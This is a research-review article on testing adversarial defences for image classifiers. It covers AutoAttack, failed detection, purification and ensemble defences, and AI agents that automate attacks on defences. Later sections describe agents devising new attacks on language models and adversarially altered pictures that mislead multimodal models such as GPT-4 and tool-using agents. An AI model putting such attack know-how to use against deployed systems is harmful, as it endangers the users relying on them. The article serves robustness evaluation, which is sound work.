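RobustBench, the public ranking, made AutoAttack the common test. According to Bunzel, it records each network's clean accuracy, accuracy under AutoAttack, architecture, place and year of publication, and whether training used extra data. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), the ranking also gives the best known accuracy for each defence. This can differ from the accuracy under AutoAttack because another attack may find errors that AutoAttack misses.

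Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimal test, not as the strongest possible attack. Talluri cites a later attack that beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended networks. Developers can also adjust a defence until it passes a fixed public test, perhaps without realising that they have only found a new way to mask the gradient.

A serious test includes an adaptive attack, designed after the defence is complete and with full knowledge of how it works. Athalye and colleagues argue that only the threat model should restrict the attacker. It makes no sense to limit computing time artificially, because a defence that takes ten seconds to break instead of one is no more robust.

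### Detecting altered pictures and refusing them

The simplest alternative to labelling every neighbour correctly is to detect altered pictures and refuse them. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers. Six were much less effective than their developers believed, even against an attacker who didn't know a detector was present. Against attacks designed for each detector, five gave no extra robustness, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple collections of pictures.

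One of the ten defences adds an extra class, "adversarial", and trains the network to put altered pictures there. On handwritten digits, this caught 98.5% of unseen altered test pictures. But an attack that also avoided the "adversarial" class succeeded every time, and the average L2 distance it needed rose only from 2.05 to 2.26.

On CIFAR-10, this kind of detector failed even without an attack designed to defeat it. To catch 70% of altered pictures, it had to reject 40% of ordinary ones. Given 1,000 ordinary pictures and ten altered ones, it would flag seven of the altered pictures and 400 of the ordinary ones.

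There is also a theoretical reason to doubt large gains from detection. Florian Tramèr showed that a robust detector implies a robust classifier at half the distance. If a system accepts every unaltered picture, and either refuses or correctly labels every neighbour within eight levels, then there is a classifier that correctly labels every neighbour within four levels without refusing any.

1. Take a picture that an attacker has altered by at most four levels, and consider all the pictures within four levels of it.
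2. The original is one of them, so the system accepts at least one.
3. Each of them is within eight levels of the original, so any picture that the system accepts has the correct label. Use that label.

Anyone who claims near-perfect detection at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 is therefore claiming that a near-perfect classifier exists at 4/255, which would be far better than any that researchers have trained. Detection may still be easier in practice, because turning the detector into that classifier may require searching an enormous number of pictures. But the implication is a good reason to check such a claim with particular care.

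### Cleaning pictures before classifying them

A purification defence is meant to undo the attacker's change. PixelDefend, one of the nine defences from 2018, uses a generative model that estimates how likely a picture is to occur naturally. It replaces each picture with the most likely one it can find nearby, and an ordinary network classifies the result. Its developers claimed a robust accuracy of 46% on CIFAR-10 and argued that attacking the whole system would be impractical because the gradient vanishes over so many steps. Athalye and colleagues approximated the gradient and reduced the accuracy to 9%. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained network gave no further robustness.

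A related defence, Defense-GAN, replaces each picture with the closest one that an image generator can produce. Athalye and colleagues found mislabelled neighbours among the pictures the generator can produce. A perfect replacement step would leave such a picture unchanged, so improving that step can't solve the problem. The actual step was imperfect, which also disrupted the attack, and the attack succeeded only 45% of the time.

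Newer versions use diffusion models. The defence adds random noise to the picture, which should drown out the attacker's small change, and the model then removes the noise. The best-known version, from 2022, reached 71.29% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the variant of AutoAttack for randomised defences. Talluri reports that this kind of defence failed when Kassis and colleagues tested it in 2025. Earlier tests had computed the gradient through the diffusion steps incorrectly and judged each picture on a single random cleaning. Kassis and colleagues also broke versions that clean a picture several times and take a majority vote, and a second group independently confirmed the findings.

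### Randomness and ensembles

Randomly changing a picture before classifying it doesn't remove the neighbours that a network usually gets wrong, though it makes an attacker's task less predictable. One ImageNet defence from 2018 resized each picture by a random amount and placed it at a random position on a blank background. Its developers' strongest attack reduced accuracy to 32.8% on pictures the network had originally labelled correctly. They dismissed an attack on many more random choices as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues carried out such an attack by averaging over the choices, and accuracy fell to 0.0%. They counted an attack as successful only if the network was wrong ten times out of ten.

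Croce and Hein found the same pattern when they adapted AutoAttack to nine cases of randomised defences. Robust accuracy was always lower than reported, and in seven of the cases by more than ten points. In the worst case it fell from 47.6% to 9.92%. (Randomized smoothing also relies on random noise, but its guarantee comes from a proof, so a better attack can't overturn it.)

Philippon and Gagné (2023) conclude in *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes* that most defences based on ensembles remain vulnerable to adaptive attacks. Ensembles combine the answers of several networks in the hope that an attacker can't mislead all of them with one change, but the networks tend to share their errors because adversarial examples transfer between them.

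### The case of Ensemble Everything Everywhere

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) introduced a defence that combined randomness with two kinds of ensemble and seemed to match the best adversarially trained networks without any adversarial training. The human eye, which sees an object through many small movements and at varying sharpness, partly inspired the design. The network receives four versions of each picture at once, at resolutions of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels, each with random noise, small shifts and slight changes of contrast and colour.

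The second idea came from the observation that when an attack makes a network's final layer represent a car instead of a dog, most of the earlier layers still represent a dog. Fort and Lakshminarayanan therefore trained a small classifier on each layer and combined the answers with a rule they call CrossMax. Suppose three layers give these scores, and an attacker has strongly distorted the third layer's scores.

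| Layer | "Dog" | "Car" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 20 |

The average scores are 1.7 for "dog" and 7 for "car", so one misled layer decides the result. CrossMax works differently.

1. Subtract each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores. The rows become (0, −2), (0, −2) and (−20, 0).
2. Subtract each class's highest remaining score from all the scores for that class. Here both are already 0, so nothing changes.
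3. Take the middle score for each class. This is 0 for "dog" and −2 for "car", so the answer is "dog".

(For the layers of a single network, the third-highest score replaces the middle one.) The attacker now has to mislead several layers in the same way.

At 8/255, three such networks combined reached 71.88% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48.16% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack's version for randomised defences. The best adversarially trained networks at the time reached 73.71% and 42.67%. Light adversarial training raised the new defence's accuracy to 78.13% and 51.28%. The CIFAR-10 results came from 128 pictures, so their standard error is about four points.

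A second piece of evidence seemed to support the same conclusion. When Fort and Lakshminarayanan altered a picture to make the network assign it to a different class, the changes often looked like that class to a person. This is common in robust networks, and it also suggested that the gradients were informative rather than masked.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defence with its public code and tested it again. They plotted the loss around a picture and found many spikes, most of which disappeared when they switched off the defence's randomness. They also checked the original attack by running it on a network whose last layer they had retrained so that every picture was certain to have a mislabelled neighbour. The attack found one only 60% of the time, so it was too weak to support a claim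 about the real network.

They then designed stronger attacks and tried them on 100 pictures from each collection. Each attack in the middle rows below builds on the one in the row above it.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| A long gradient search | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Search on a version without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
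| Average over the randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Further tuning | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best result for each picture, with a second attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |

On CIFAR-10, accuracy dropped most when the attack replaced CrossMax with a plain average during the search and then tried the resulting images on the full defence. CrossMax had been masking the gradient, so attacking a slightly different network worked better than attacking the defence itself, as it had with thermometer encoding. None of these methods was new, and Zhang and colleagues comment that breaking a defence now mostly requires applying known techniques carefully.

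The first version of this re-evaluation reported a robust accuracy close to zero, but *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) showed that the attack had exceeded its budget. The attack ran for up to 20 rounds, and each round allowed a change of eight levels from the previous round's result instead of from the original picture. After four rounds the change had reached about 30 levels, and after 20 it could reach 160. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged and corrected the mistake. Their new procedure saves the altered pictures to disk, and a separate program checks them against the original data as well as the original defence, because a mislabelled picture proves that a defence has failed only if its distance from the original is known to be within the budget.

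Some disagreement remains. Fort reports a preliminary robust accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100 for a larger network than the one in the public code. The combined networks behind the original claims were never public, so nobody outside the project has tested the 72% figure directly. Even Fort's figure is well below the 48% first claimed and probably below the 42.67% that adversarial training had already reached.

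Fort also argues that some of the successful attacks shouldn't count as failures. At a lecture, he showed the audience two pictures altered within the budget and gave them a short list of classes to choose from. Like the network, most people classified the altered house as a road and the altered sea as a mountain. Two pictures and a short list of answers are weak evidence, but the result is consistent with Bartoldson and colleagues' finding that some pictures altered within the same budget were invalid. Zhang and colleagues looked at their own adversarial examples and found that some of the changes made sense to a person and others didn't. They conclude that interpretable gradients are not a reliable sign of robustness.

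### A current claim of 76.63%

In *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) make a similar claim for a newer defence. They report a robust accuracy of 76.63% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, slightly above the best figure in RobustBench. Training took about 1/358 of the computation used for a leading adversarially trained network. Their network represents a picture with many small oscillators, each a point on a circle. Over a few steps, neighbouring oscillators rotate into closer alignment, which might stop a small disturbance from growing. Before learning the labels, the network learns to predict its representation of one altered view of a picture from another view.

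Because the oscillators start in random positions, Habibi and colleagues used the version of AutoAttack for randomised defences. It contains two of the usual four attacks and averages the gradient over 20 runs. They also ran several other tests.

| Test on CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No attack | 86.81% |
| Square Attack | 81.81% |
| Projected gradient descent, 10 steps | 79.80% |
| AutoAttack for randomised defences | 76.63% |
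| Projected gradient descent, 100 steps | 76.10% |
| Adversarial examples made for a ResNet-50 | 70.59% |

It is reassuring that more steps find more errors and that the attack that ignores gradients is weaker than those that use them. The last row is a concern because pictures designed to fool a completely different network cause more errors than attacks with full access to this one, which is the second warning sign on the list above. This also means that the headline figure, this network's robust accuracy, is at most 70.59%, whatever AutoAttack finds. Habibi and colleagues accept that stronger adaptive attacks may lower this figure further.

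They don't report an attack designed for the oscillators, or what happens as the attack budget grows, so we can't check whether an unlimited attack always succeeds. They trained a version without random starting positions, which scored 76.81% under the same protocol. The standard four-part AutoAttack would work on that version and allow a direct comparison with RobustBench, but they don't report that result. They also didn't test the method on ImageNet.

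The results also depend heavily on details of the design. When each oscillator moves on a sphere in four dimensions instead of on a circle, clean accuracy rises to 92.06% and robust accuracy falls to 0.03%. In a table of exploratory runs, two networks with identical listed settings have robust accuracies of 75.85% and 30.13%. Habibi and colleagues suggest that the circle forces the oscillators into a consensus that an attacker can't easily disturb. It might instead mask the gradient. Researchers could test this by making adversarial examples for the four-dimensional networks, which are easy to attack, and trying them on the others.

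The claim isn't refuted, since 70.59% would still be remarkable without adversarial training. But Ensemble Everything Everywhere also kept 62% under AutoAttack, and an attack designed for it then reduced that to 11%. Until somebody tests this defence with an attack designed for it, we can learn little from the figure about how many pictures really have no mislabelled neighbour.

### Defence testing by AI agents

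Designing an attack for every new defence takes expert time, so researchers have begun to give the task to AI agents. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) used published defences to build a test of how well agents do this. They searched more than 600,000 papers and chose 211 that proposed distinct defences and had public code. They got the code to run for only 46 of these, mostly because the rest needed outdated software or lacked instructions. Outsiders would therefore struggle to retest most of these defences.

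Carlini and colleagues took 51 working defences from the 46 papers and added 24 simplified ones from a teaching course. An agent breaks a defence if its attack reduces accuracy to less than half the accuracy on clean images. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the 24 teaching examples (75%) but only six of the 51 real defences, although one caption in the paper gives the number as nine. Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 13 teaching examples and 11 real defences. It got 31 of the real defences to run in a usable form, obtained gradients for 22, and made a one-step attack work on 13. When a defence masked its gradient, the agents never found the correct way around the masking. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an early version of TensorFlow, a common software library.

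Those agents date from early 2025, and AI systems have since become much better at programming, so the rates don't show what an agent can do now. Even then, an attempt cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, cheap enough to repeat for every new paper. In *Claudini* (2026), more recent agents with access to a library of earlier methods devised new attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing ones. If agents can do the same for image classifiers, new attacks may soon break a defence that survives today's.

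AUTO-ART, Talluri's software, automates the testing in a more conventional way. It offers more than 50 attacks, and checks for signs of masking before it runs the ones that need more computation. Talluri reports that 92% of the networks the software flagged for masking did mask their gradients. The figure doesn't measure how many masked networks the software missed, which matters more to someone relying on a clean result. The software also tests several kinds of change, and for leading CIFAR-10 networks the worst result was 23.5 points below the average. In an earlier study that Talluri cites, Dai and colleagues tested 16 networks against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths. When the attacker could choose the worst attack, the networks did worse than random guessing.

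### Altered pictures and multimodal models

An attacker usually has no access to the gradients of a large multimodal model, which answers questions about pictures, but can try adversarial examples made for other networks. Fort and Lakshminarayanan found that these examples work better on other models when the change to the image is built from patterns at several resolutions. They used this method with publicly available networks to make pictures that misled large commercial models. Zhang and colleagues, who broke the defence, still count this among the useful results of the work and mention GPT-4 as one of the models affected.

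Talluri also cites work by Wu and colleagues on agents that act on what they see. Altered pictures exposed weaknesses in how the agents located things in an image and how they used their tools. Such errors can lead to a wrong action, not just a wrong label. These studies show that the problem isn't limited to classifiers with a fixed list of classes. They involve older models, so they don't measure how often altered pictures mislead current ones.

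### A checklist for reading a robustness paper

1. Which distance and budget does the claim cover, and how many test pictures support it? With 100 pictures, the figure can easily be several points off.
2. What is the lowest accuracy under any attack in the paper, including attacks made for other networks? That is the figure to remember, even if the abstract gives a higher one.
3. Has anyone designed an attack for this particular defence, and was it someone other than the developers?
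4. If the defence is random or cleans the picture first, did the attack average over enough runs and use correct gradients through every step?
5. Does accuracy fall to zero as the budget grows?
6. Did a separate program check that the altered pictures were within the budget?
7. Are the code and the trained network public, and do they still run?
8. How does the defence cope with other kinds of change, such as a different distance or a small shift?
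9. How many unaltered pictures does it mislabel or refuse, compared with an undefended network of the same design?
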